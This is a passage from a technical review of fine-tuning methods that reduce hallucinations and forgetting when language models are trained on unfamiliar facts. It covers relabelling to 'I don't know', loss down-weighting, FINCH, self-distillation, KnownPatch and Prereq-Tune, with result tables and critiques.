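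To measure the dynamic conflict, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the MMLU questions it knew best. Its score then rose on 69 percent of the questions where it had been below 0.5. That figure overstates the conflict, because the score was the probability of the correct letter and any rise counted, however small. On TriviaQA, where they scored ten sampled answers, the score rose on only 12 to 23 percent of the low-scoring questions.

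Their method, CRaFT, discards relabelling candidates whose scores do not fall during this trial run. It relabels the remaining questions on which the model's ten answers differ most, and keeps the original answers to the known questions on which the ten answers agree most. Zhu and colleagues trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with four refusals for every ordinary answer. The results below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and each refusal rate is 100% minus the rates of correct and wrong answers.

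| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: refused | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: wrong | Natural Questions: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% |
| No fine-tuning, prompt allows "I don't know" | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% |
| Fine-tuning on original answers | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% | 21.0% | 48.5% | 30.5% |
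| Relabelling by correctness | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% |

Relabelling lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 21.4 points compared with the untouched model, but fine-tuning on the original answers also lowered it by 11.8 points. If a correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, relabelling scores better than fine-tuning on the original answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is above 0.39, and better than the untouched model when the penalty is above 1.07. This model had already been instruction-tuned, so a developer who only wants fewer wrong answers might do as well by changing the prompt.

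CRaFT doesn't recover the lost answers on TriviaQA. It gave slightly fewer correct answers than plain relabelling and refused more often, and its advantage lies in having fewer errors. Zhu and colleagues rank it higher on a score of their own, which simplifies to

correct − wrong · (correct₀ / wrong₀),

where the zeros mark the untouched model. This sets the cost of an error at 2.0 on TriviaQA and about 0.7 on Natural Questions, simply because the untouched model did better on the first. With k = 0.5, plain relabelling would beat CRaFT on TriviaQA. A developer should choose k from the application and recompute the ranking.

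Totals like these also don't show which questions the model declined, so *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides the test questions by whether the initial model answered them correctly.

### How labelling errors become learned refusals

Mislabelling a known question as unknown is especially harmful with relabelling, and R-Tuning often makes this error because it judges each question by a single answer. If the base model gets a question right 60 percent of the time, this method will label it unknown 40 percent of the time. Kang and colleagues' rule, which labels a question unknown if more than six of 12 answers are wrong, reduces the error rate to about 16 percent. With SliCK's 170 answers, it is practically zero.

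How answers are graded matters as much as how they are sampled. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* had Llama 3.2 3B answer each training question five times and relabelled the questions it never got right. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, exact matching agreed with a human grader on 63 percent of the answers, and a language-model judge agreed on 93 percent. Exact matching classed 67 percent of the questions as completely unknown, compared with 48 percent for the judge, so using it would have wrongly added nearly a fifth of the dataset to the unknown examples.

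These models write an answer and then add a marker if they are unsure. The R-Tuning model added the marker to 50.2 percent of its correct answers on HaluEval, 75.3 percent on a medical exam and 44.4 percent on science questions. The model trained with the newer method, which also gives more weight to well-known examples, marked 25.4 percent of its correct answers on HaluEval when the labels came from exact matching and 11.4 percent when they came from the judge.

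Fewer false alarms also meant fewer warnings about real errors. The table gives shares of all HaluEval questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Training method and grading | Correct, no marker | Wrong, no marker | Marked as unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Weighted, exact matching | 23% | 18% | 59% |
| Weighted, language-model judge | 26% | 31% | 43% |

If users ignore every marked answer, R-Tuning is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about half the reward for a correct one. The judge's labels are more accurate but give the model fewer examples of uncertainty, and the table doesn't show the two effects separately. A developer who switches to better labels may also need to move the cut-off.

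That cut-off should depend on how harmful errors are. With k = 1.5, the value implied by Kang and colleagues' second set of rewards, the threshold k/(1 + k) is 60 percent, so the developer would relabel questions the base model answers correctly less often than that. SliCK's rule suits a much lower k. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, so the threshold is a starting point that the developer can adjust using held-out questions.

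Moving the cut-off does not solve the problem of questions near it. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting data by accuracy produces noisy labels near the boundary, and that models trained on them either abstain or hallucinate too much. One alternative is to relabel by semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning and needs no reference answers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) reports up to 8.7 percent fewer hallucinations than R-Tuning and its entropy-based variant in short answers, and up to 30.1 percent fewer in long ones. Relabelling by semantic entropy would miss questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, because those answers agree.

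### Whether declining carries over to new topics

Zhu and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA, so their Natural Questions results test transfer. The model trained on relabelled data refused 57 percent of the Natural Questions items, compared with 41 percent on TriviaQA, as it should on a harder set. But correct answers fell from 40.3 to 17.2 percent. A model fine-tuned on the original answers showed most of the same drop, with only 21.0 percent correct. It also failed to answer 30.5 percent of the questions even though its training data contained no relabelled refusals, so some of the loss probably comes from the training set-up.

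When prompted to admit ignorance, the original model answered 31.1 percent of questions correctly and 38.6 percent wrongly. Training on relabelled examples instead gave 13.9 percentage points fewer correct answers and 13.0 points fewer wrong ones, a poor trade-off unless wrong answers are especially harmful. Transfer worked better with multiple-choice questions. After training on MMLU, the same model gave only 1.2 points fewer correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 3.3 points fewer wrong ones.

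Relabelling only part of a dataset may have little effect if the rest still contains unknown facts. In the claim-rewriting experiments, refusals had little influence when the other answers contained unknown claims.

Training a model to say "I don't know" may not carry over to questions with supplied documents either. *Sufficient Context* (2024) trained models that answer from retrieved text, replacing some of the training answers with "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers but still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

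### Long answers and rejection of single tokens

"I don't know" is a poor training target for a biography when the model can get half the facts right. For long answers, Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning with a reward model that adds 2 points for each claim it classifies as correct and subtracts 3 for each it classifies as false. A reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar facts, and if it scores a false claim as true, training encourages the model to make more claims like it.

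Their remedy applies the blind-guess idea to the reward model. They trained it on answers written by the same base model. Those answers are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores to answers it couldn't assess. The share of true facts in biographies rose from 47 percent with SFT to 53 percent with a standard reward model and 64 percent with the cautious reward model. For plots of books and films, the shares were 45, 54 and 80 percent. Training with the cautious reward model also produced at least as many true facts as SFT, so the gains did not come merely from writing less.

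SEAL stays within SFT and works on single tokens. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, add a special rejection token to the vocabulary. When the model's most probable token differs from the target token y, they move part of the target probability to the rejection token:

α = τ · (1 − p(y) / p_max).

Here p(y) is the probability of the target token, p_max is the highest probability the model gives to any token, and τ is a cap, set to 0.5. Suppose the model gives 1987 a probability of 0.01 as John Estes's birth year and gives the most likely year 0.04. Then α = 0.5 · (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and the training target is 62.5 percent "1987" and 37.5 percent rejection. A second term in the loss penalizes rejection when the model already predicts the right token. No one has to label examples as known or unknown beforehand,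 because the loss is calculated from the model's current probabilities.

Unlike relabelling, SEAL leaves at least half of the target on the unfamiliar answer. As the model learns that answer, 1987, α shrinks to zero and the example becomes ordinary SFT, so SEAL probably needs early stopping more than relabelling does. Huang and colleagues trained for three epochs.

In its main form, SEAL compares eight candidate continuations at a time during generation and penalizes those where the rejection token is probable, but it doesn't refuse to answer. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of short questions, calculated from Huang and colleagues' results. Filtering here means training only on the questions the base model answered correctly.

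| Model | Base model | SFT | Filtering | SEAL, training only | SEAL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 35.2% | 37.2% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.6% | 30.5% | 31.8% | 31.5% | 32.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40.1% | 37.1% | 37.5% | 37.8% | 38.9% |

The training change alone did about as well as filtering. The penalty added another 1 to 1.5 points, though part of that gain may come from searching over eight candidates, which the other methods did not do. SEAL helped more with long answers. For Llama 3 8B, it raised the factual accuracy score on biographies from 25.0 to 29.8 and the average number of correct claims from 13.9 to 17.7. Scores on two tests of instruction following hardly changed.

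Xu and colleagues later tested SEAL without the wider search and got mixed results. The average score on their three factual tests rose from 73.0 to 75.0 for Qwen3-8B, fell from 74.0 to 73.0 for Qwen3-4B and stayed at about 71.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. These results don't suggest a dependable gain, though they provide little evidence about recall from memory because the tests supply documents.

SEAL can also produce refusals if the developer lets the model generate the rejection token and replaces any answer containing it with a refusal. On 500 questions about entities of varying popularity, half of them known to the model, the token had a probability below 0.1 for 75.2 percent of the known questions and was among the top three predictions for 77.8 percent of the unknown ones. Huang and colleagues found that this version answered more known questions correctly than R-Tuning and declined more unknown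 ones. Raising τ made it decline more often but answer fewer known questions, and changing τ requires retraining the model.

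## Keeping the examples but limiting the damage

Relabelling throws away the original answers to the unknown examples. Down-weighting keeps them but makes them count for less in the loss. Other methods instead change the learning rate, train only some of the parameters, or reorder the examples. At least one of these methods lets the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones, which filtering, early stopping and relabelling can't do.

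### Giving unfamiliar text less weight

Most down-weighting methods need no labels, because they treat a high loss as a sign that the model doesn't know something. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these methods. In the table, p is the probability the model gives to the target token, and τ is a constant.

| Method | Acts on | Rule |
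|---|---|---|
| FLOW | whole responses | gives low-loss responses more weight than high-loss ones |
| TALR | tokens | multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ) |
| DFT | tokens | multiplies each token's gradient by p |
| STM | tokens | ignores tokens whose loss is above a threshold |

When a model trains on a token, part of the gradient raises the score from which the model computes that token's probability, p. In ordinary SFT, the size of this push is 1 − p. If the model gives 1987 a probability of 0.01 as John Estes's birth year, the push is 0.99, about ten times the push on a familiar token with a probability of 0.90. DFT multiplies both pushes by p, which leaves about 0.01 for 1987 and 0.09 for the familiar token, so the familiar token's push is now about nine times as large. With TALR and τ = 2, the two pushes are about equal.

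DFT and TALR probably delay memorization more than they prevent it, because they give a token more weight as its probability p rises. If the probability of 1987 ever reaches 0.5, DFT pushes it up harder than at any other point. A developer who trains for many epochs may therefore still need to stop early.

A high loss is also only a rough sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A token can have a high loss because the response uses an unusual phrase or follows a layout that the developer wants to teach. Giving such tokens less weight slows down learning of the task itself.

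PRISM, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, acts only on words that state facts. They extract the individual facts from each training response and give every sentence a risk score between 0 and 1, with a higher score for weaker support. A sentence that relies on a riskier one takes over its score. On the fact-bearing tokens, PRISM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = λ · r · (−log(1 − p)),

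where r is the risk score and λ sets the overall strength. The penalty grows as the model becomes more confident in a risky token. It applies only if the target token is already the most probable one and would remain so after its probability fell from p to (1 − r) · p. Suppose p is 0.80, r is 0.5 and the closest competitor has a probability of 0.10. Cutting the target to 0.40 would raise the competitor to 0.30, so the penalty applies. A competitor at 0.15 would rise to 0.45 and overtake the target, so PRISM would leave the token alone.

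The penalty therefore has no effect on 1987 until the model has learned to prefer it. Also, the risk score measures how well supported a statement is, not whether the model knows it. John Estes's birth year is correct, so it could get a low score and almost no penalty. To prevent induced hallucinations, a developer would probably do better with a score based on a sampling test such as SliCK.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests, compared with standard SFT, by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.7 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The average on general tests did not fall for any of the models. The factual tests came with documents, so they show little about recall from memory. The strength of the penalty had an erratic effect on Qwen3-4B's general average, which was 75.4 with no penalty, 74.2 with λ = 0.01, 77.1 with 0.1 and 73.3 with 0.5.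 Chance probably explains part of these differences.

### A test on 200 invented authors

Prashant and colleagues tested the four loss-based methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. They trained on 90 percent of the pairs, then asked 400 reworded multiple-choice questions. They also measured the average change on four general benchmarks: two common-sense tests, the MMLU exam and the IFEval test of instruction following. The table also includes LoRA and SFT with a low learning rate for comparison, along with FINCH, the team's own method.

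| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general benchmarks | Llama 3 8B: new facts | Llama 3 8B: general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FLOW | 77.5% | −8.0 | 76.0% | −12.2 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
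| DFT | 55.8% | −1.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 |
| STM | 53.8% | +0.6 | 50.8% | −3.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

With Qwen3-4B, the more a down-weighting method protected general ability, the less the model learned. STM did no harm, but the model learned almost nothing about the authors. With Llama 3 8B, the model learned nothing under STM and its IFEval score still fell by 12.3 points, while FLOW did more damage than standard SFT.

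Lowering the learning rate beat TALR on both measures with both models. The comparison somewhat favors the low rate, because Prashant and colleagues chose it by checking how much the model forgot but tuned the other methods for accuracy on the new task. But a developer who monitors held-out known facts can choose a learning rate the same way, so a low rate is a sensible baseline to try before any of the four methods.

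The low scores of DFT and STM aren't a problem in themselves if the developer doesn't want the model to learn the unfamiliar facts. But TOFU teaches little besides facts, so it can't show whether a model trained with these methods would still learn a useful skill. Prashant and colleagues also tested chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, a language with little pre-training text. Across the three tasks, STM, DFT and TALR sometimes protected general ability better than standard SFT, but with much lower accuracy on the task itself.

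None of the general benchmarks measures induced hallucination directly. A lower MMLU score may mean that the model has lost facts, or that it has become worse at reasoning or at multiple-choice questions. TruthfulQA and HaluEval come a little closer. On TruthfulQA, where the model has to choose the truth over a common misconception, Qwen3-4B lost 13.9 points after standard SFT, 11.7 with FLOW, 5.4 with TALR, 4.9 with DFT and 0.7 with STM. On HaluEval, where it has to pick the false answer from a pair, standard SFT lowered its score by 9.8 points, while TALR, DFT and STM raised it slightly. Both tests measure recognition, so counting induced hallucinations would require asking the models open questions that they had answered reliably before training.

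### Smaller steps when the loss is high

FINCH leaves every token at full weight and changes the learning rate instead. Prashant and colleagues derived it from a limit on how much one training update can raise the loss on old tasks:

increase in old-task loss ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The average old-task loss can't rise by more than the largest change in the log-probability of any old answer. For small updates, that change is at most proportional to the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient in turn is at most proportional to √L, because a model whose predictions are close to the targets has little to correct. At small learning rates, the second term hardly matters.

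To hold the first term constant, FINCH sets

η = min( η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max ),

where L̄ is a running average of the batch losses, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and η_max is a cap. At a loss of 4, the learning rate is half what it would be at a loss of 1. At a loss of 0.25, it is twice as high, unless it reaches the cap.

On the author questions, FINCH taught Qwen3-4B as much as standard SFT did and left its scores on the general benchmarks almost unchanged. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 under standard SFT. Over the three tasks and two models, standard SFT lowered general benchmark scores by a total of 61.9 points, and FINCH lowered them by 3.9. Limiting the size of the gradient didn't have the same effect. When Prashant and colleagues cut the limit to a thousandth of its usual value, Qwen3-4B still lost 7.1 points and answered only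 71.8 percent of the author questions correctly.

The experimental results are better evidence for FINCH than the bound is. The bound's derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each update. It also uses the same constants for every old fact, although some facts may be much easier to disturb than others. The total forgetting allowed by the bound grows with every update, so the bound doesn't rule out serious forgetting in a long training run.

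FINCH may be less suitable for data that mixes known and unknown facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage came after the model had learned the task and started to memorize the unknown examples. By then the loss has fallen, so FINCH raises the learning rate. The author questions don't mix known and unknown facts, so a developer whose data does should monitor held-out known facts throughout a FINCH run.

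### Guessing, limited capacity or interference

All of these methods reduce the influence of unfamiliar text, but they don't explain why learning one fact should damage another. Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The first is Schulman's behavioral explanation, that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. If so, unknown facts should do similar damage whatever they are about. The second is that the model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. The third is interference, in which case new facts should mainly disturb stored facts about similar names.

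Their experiment with invented places helps to separate these explanations. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others had random codes, while the question, the countries and the training settings stayed the same. With a million new facts, the model lost 39 points on held-out known facts when the names were realistic and between 0 and 4 points when they were codes.

Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for each kind of name were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

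| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rose with the similarity of the names, but the answers made little difference. With a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for realistic place names and about 4 points for codes, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or more codes.

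These results count strongly against limited capacity as the explanation, since a million facts about codes should take up a lot of room. They are also hard to reconcile with a general habit of guessing, because the model saw the same number of unknown facts in each condition. But the model might learn a narrower habit, such as guessing whenever a name looks like the ones in its training questions. A random code looks nothing like Milan, so this habit would also do more harm when the training questions use realistic names.

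Measurements inside the model also support the interference explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the vectors for the held-out places moved during training. In the first epoch, the vectors moved by about 5 percent with both realistic names and codes, probably because the model was learning to answer in the right format. The shift then stayed at about 5 percent with codes but grew to about 11 percent with realistic names as the model learned the new facts.

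A simple model of memory shows how such interference could work. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a vector k for the subject to a vector u for the answer. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of any answer y for Milan by approximately

η · [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] · [k_Bergadena · k_Milan],

where ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction for Bergadena. The first bracket describes which answers gain, and Greece gains the most. The second measures how similar the two places are to the model. If Bergadena resembles Milan, some of the push toward Greece reaches Milan as well, and after enough such pushes Greece may overtake Italy.

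Kaplan and colleagues present this account as qualitative, and the measured similarities do not fit it numerically. In their formula, interference grows with the number of new facts times the average squared similarity. By the table's figures, a million codes should disturb old facts more than 10,000 realistic names do, since 1,000,000 · 0.45² is about 40 times as large as 10,000 · 0.71². But the measured loss was at most 4 points for the codes and 10.3 for the names. A similarity of 0.45 may therefore mostly reflect features that nearly all names share and that cause little interference. The experiment also used only one kind of fact and one small model.

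### What each explanation implies for filtering and relabelling

If fine-tuning mainly teaches guessing, every unknown example does about the same harm, whatever its subject. In that case, filtering works because it removes practice in guessing, and relabelling should work even better because it replaces that practice with practice in declining to answer. It would then make sense to filter or relabel by familiarity alone.

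Limited capacity fits the evidence poorly as an explanation, because a few thousand unknown facts were enough to cause damage in several experiments. If capacity were the problem, the damage would depend on the number of new facts, so filtering would be important for very large datasets but hardly worth the trouble for a few thousand examples. Relabelling would also help, since a single reply takes up much less capacity than thousands of separate answers.

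Because of interference, it matters more which names appear in the data. A company could leave in unknown facts about part numbers and concentrate on filtering those about people and places, particularly ones with names similar to those its users ask about. Relabelling might be riskier because the model still trains on the unfamiliar names, and every relabelled example pushes it toward the same reply. These pushes add up for similar names, whereas pushes toward many different answers partly cancel out. The model could then refuse some questions it knows the answers to, instead of answering them wrongly. Zhu and colleagues observed something like this when the target for one question was an answer and the target for a similar question was "I don't know".

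These are inferences from the three explanations, and nobody seems to have tested them by filtering or relabelling realistic names and codes separately. The relabelling results of Gekhman and colleagues don't show which explanation is right, because all three predict less damage when the model no longer has to memorize the new answers.

### Training only the attention layers

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. Developers can freeze either kind, leaving its parameters unchanged during fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tried this on their mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.

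| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All (standard SFT) | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Input side of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Output side of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the right answer format but not the unknown facts. Accuracy on the known training questions was 94.6 percent, compared with 99.0 percent after standard SFT. The intermediate rows suggest that attention layers aren't special in themselves, since the model kept more old facts when it learned fewer new ones.

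The 93.1 percent is about the same as the peak of the standard run, so freezing the feed-forward layers didn't preserve more than a well-timed early stop would have. Freezing did make the stopping time much less important, as filtering did for Gekhman and colleagues, but without labeling any examples. It has the same drawback as filtering when the developer wants the model to learn new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues are inconsistent about how much to freeze. In discussing the larger models, they write that training all the attention parameters still causes forgetting and that only one part of those parameters should be trained. But their 1.5B model scored higher when all the attention parameters were trained (93.1 percent) than when only one part was (90.1 to 92.7 percent). A developer with a different model should first try training all the attention parameters and test the result on held-out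 known facts.

### Learning new facts with self-distillation

Self-distillation is for developers who do want the new facts. They save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, call it the teacher and freeze it. As training continues, they penalize the model for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model),

where L_task is the ordinary loss and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's.

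It may seem that this penalty should also prevent the model from learning anything new. A short calculation shows why it needn't. If λ is 1, and leaving aside the temperature that the method also applies, the loss for a new answer a is lowest when the model gives each token v the probability

p(v) = ½ · [v = a] + ½ · t(v),

where t(v) is the teacher's probability and [v = a] is 1 for the new answer and 0 for every other token. If the teacher gave 1987 a probability of 0.01, the best value is 0.505. The model can therefore learn 1987 as its most probable answer while keeping the teacher's relative preferences among all the other years.

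Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on known facts for one epoch, saved that model as the teacher, and then trained on the full mixture with self-distillation. After 50 epochs, the model had learned 93.4 percent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 percent for standard SFT. Its accuracy on held-out known facts was 90.8 percent, about 2 points below the peak, whereas standard SFT lost about 15 points. In the experiment with realistic names, self-distillation also kept the vectors for known places from moving more than about 5 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, accuracy on held-out known facts settled at about 95 percent, 2 to 3 points below training on known facts alone.

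Self-distillation also protected some facts that the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown questions, Qwen 2.5-1.5B ended at about 58 percent with self-distillation and 43 percent with standard SFT. The method did not help on WeaklyKnown questions.

The best teacher was a copy of the model from after the first epoch. Later copies had already started to lose known facts. A copy from before fine-tuning worked worst, possibly because it held the model back from learning the question-and-answer format. A larger λ protected more old facts but made the model learn new ones more slowly.

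Methods that limit changes to the parameters did much less well in the same setting. The table gives the best result for each.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from an earlier copy | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC, which protects parameters that known facts seem to depend on | 94.8% | 82.6% |
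| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on known facts to 86.9 percent, but the model learned only 44.4 percent of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues think such penalties fail because they restrict harmless changes as much as harmful ones of the same size. Self-distillation instead restricts changes in the model's answers.

The main drawback is that the developer has to run the teacher on every training batch and keep a second copy of the model in memory. In a test with 10,000 realistic names, Kaplan and colleagues compared the model with its teacher on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. The model lost about 3 points on held-out known facts, much like with full self-distillation, but about 10 points when they used 76 random tokens instead. A developer might therefore be able to reduce the computation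 by saving the teacher's top predictions once instead of recomputing them every epoch.

### Results on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also tested both methods on 15,000 Alpaca examples, without giving either method any labels. The preference scores come from the fourth epoch and the accuracy figures from the end of the fifth.

| Training method | Responses preferred to the reference | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Distance from the best checkpoint |
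|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Self-distillation and attention-only training both left the model more accurate on known facts than it was before fine-tuning, while standard SFT left it less accurate. Self-distillation's small advantage in preferred responses could be due to chance. The lower preference score for attention-only training may be a real loss, but that model scored 50.3 percent after the second epoch, when its accuracy on known facts was 85.2 percent, so a developer who chose that checkpoint would have given up very little.

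Standard SFT, stopped before accuracy fell, produced the best checkpoint for known facts, at 86.9 percent. With only 229 questions, standard SFT's lead over the other two methods could easily be due to chance. As in the controlled experiment, self-distillation and freezing seem to help mainly by making the stopping point less critical, rather than by raising peak accuracy. Self-distillation also lets training continue until the model has learned the new facts.

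### Ending with known examples

Dang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples. Their method, KnownPatch, ends training with a small set of facts that the model already knew. They tested it on facts about their invented people under difficult conditions, where known examples made up the last 5, 10 or 20 percent of the data and all the earlier examples were unknown. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples in random order.

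The model trained with KnownPatch was more accurate on facts learned before fine-tuning than the model trained in random order, even when only 5 percent of the examples were known. With 20 percent known, it came close to a model trained entirely on known facts, and did slightly better on real questions from EntityQuestions. The KnownPatch and random-order models saw the same data, so the order must explain the difference.

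When Dang and colleagues left one kind of fact, such as birth years, out of the final set of known examples, the model still recovered much of its accuracy on those facts. The final examples therefore probably did more than refresh particular facts.

Their explanation is that unknown examples reduce the model's attention to the person's name in the question. They measured this attention as the model began its answer, averaging over layers 12 to 24 of 28. Attention to the name and accuracy on known facts both fell as the share of unknown examples rose. Ending training with known examples restored both. Ghosal and colleagues had also found that training on obscure facts drew attention away from the subject of a question.

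This correlation doesn't show that the loss of attention to names causes the errors, so Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. The penalty substantially reduced the loss of accuracy on real questions and on the kind of fact affected by unknown examples. But it also lowered average accuracy by 3.7 percent in a model trained only on known facts, because known examples normally increase attention to names and the penalty prevented that increase. This suggests that freezing the attention layers would be a poor idea, and Kaplan's experiments favored training them and freezing the feed-forward layers instead.

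If the model pays less attention to the name, it has to rely more on the rest of the question, so errors should spread to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year was odd, and tested them on variants about known people.

| Test question compared with the training task | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
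|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Similar wording mattered far more than similar meaning. This resembles the interference between similar names, except that here the rest of the question is similar. A developer should therefore phrase some held-out questions like the training questions, since the damage will probably appear in those first.

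KnownPatch needs only a small set of examples that the model clearly knows, which is easier to obtain than labels for a whole dataset. Dang and colleagues make this argument in an earlier version of their paper and note that imperfect filters leave some unknown facts behind. For 10,000 training examples, a 5 percent patch is 500 examples. If a quarter of the candidates are HighlyKnown, the developer has to test about 2,000 questions to find them, with at most ten greedy answers each. The results concern old facts, so developers who want the model to keep the new facts too should check that the final known examples haven't weakened them.

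### Learning the facts before the skill

Another idea is to teach the model the new facts before fine-tuning, so that they are no longer unknown. Ordinary pre-training isn't a safe way to do this. When Dang and colleagues put new facts about their invented people into further pre-training, the model again lost facts it had known. With one example per update, accuracy on known birth years was 41.9 percent when all the training facts were known and 1.9 percent when the birth years in the training data were new. With larger batches, which meant far fewer updates, the gap was much smaller, at 65.5 percent versus 56.0 percent.

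Liu and colleagues, who supplied the John Estes example, developed Prereq-Tune, which keeps the new facts in a separate set of parameters. They first train one set of LoRA parameters, called an adapter, on the facts that the fine-tuning examples require. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the task. By the time the model sees the question about John Estes, the first adapter has already stored 1987, so the example can teach the model to recall a stored answer instead of making one up. After training, they remove the first adapter and keep the second.

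Because the facts are only a temporary aid, they don't have to be true. Liu and colleagues can invent people and give the same person different birth years in different fact adapters. The skill adapter can't memorize one year that matches every fact adapter, so it has to learn to give the year in the current one.

If the behavioral explanation is right, Prereq-Tune should work because the model never practices answering without knowing the fact. If interference is the cause, it should work because the new facts are removed with their adapter. A developer who wants the facts as well as the skill could keep both adapters, but the new facts could then interfere with old ones as they do in ordinary fine-tuning.
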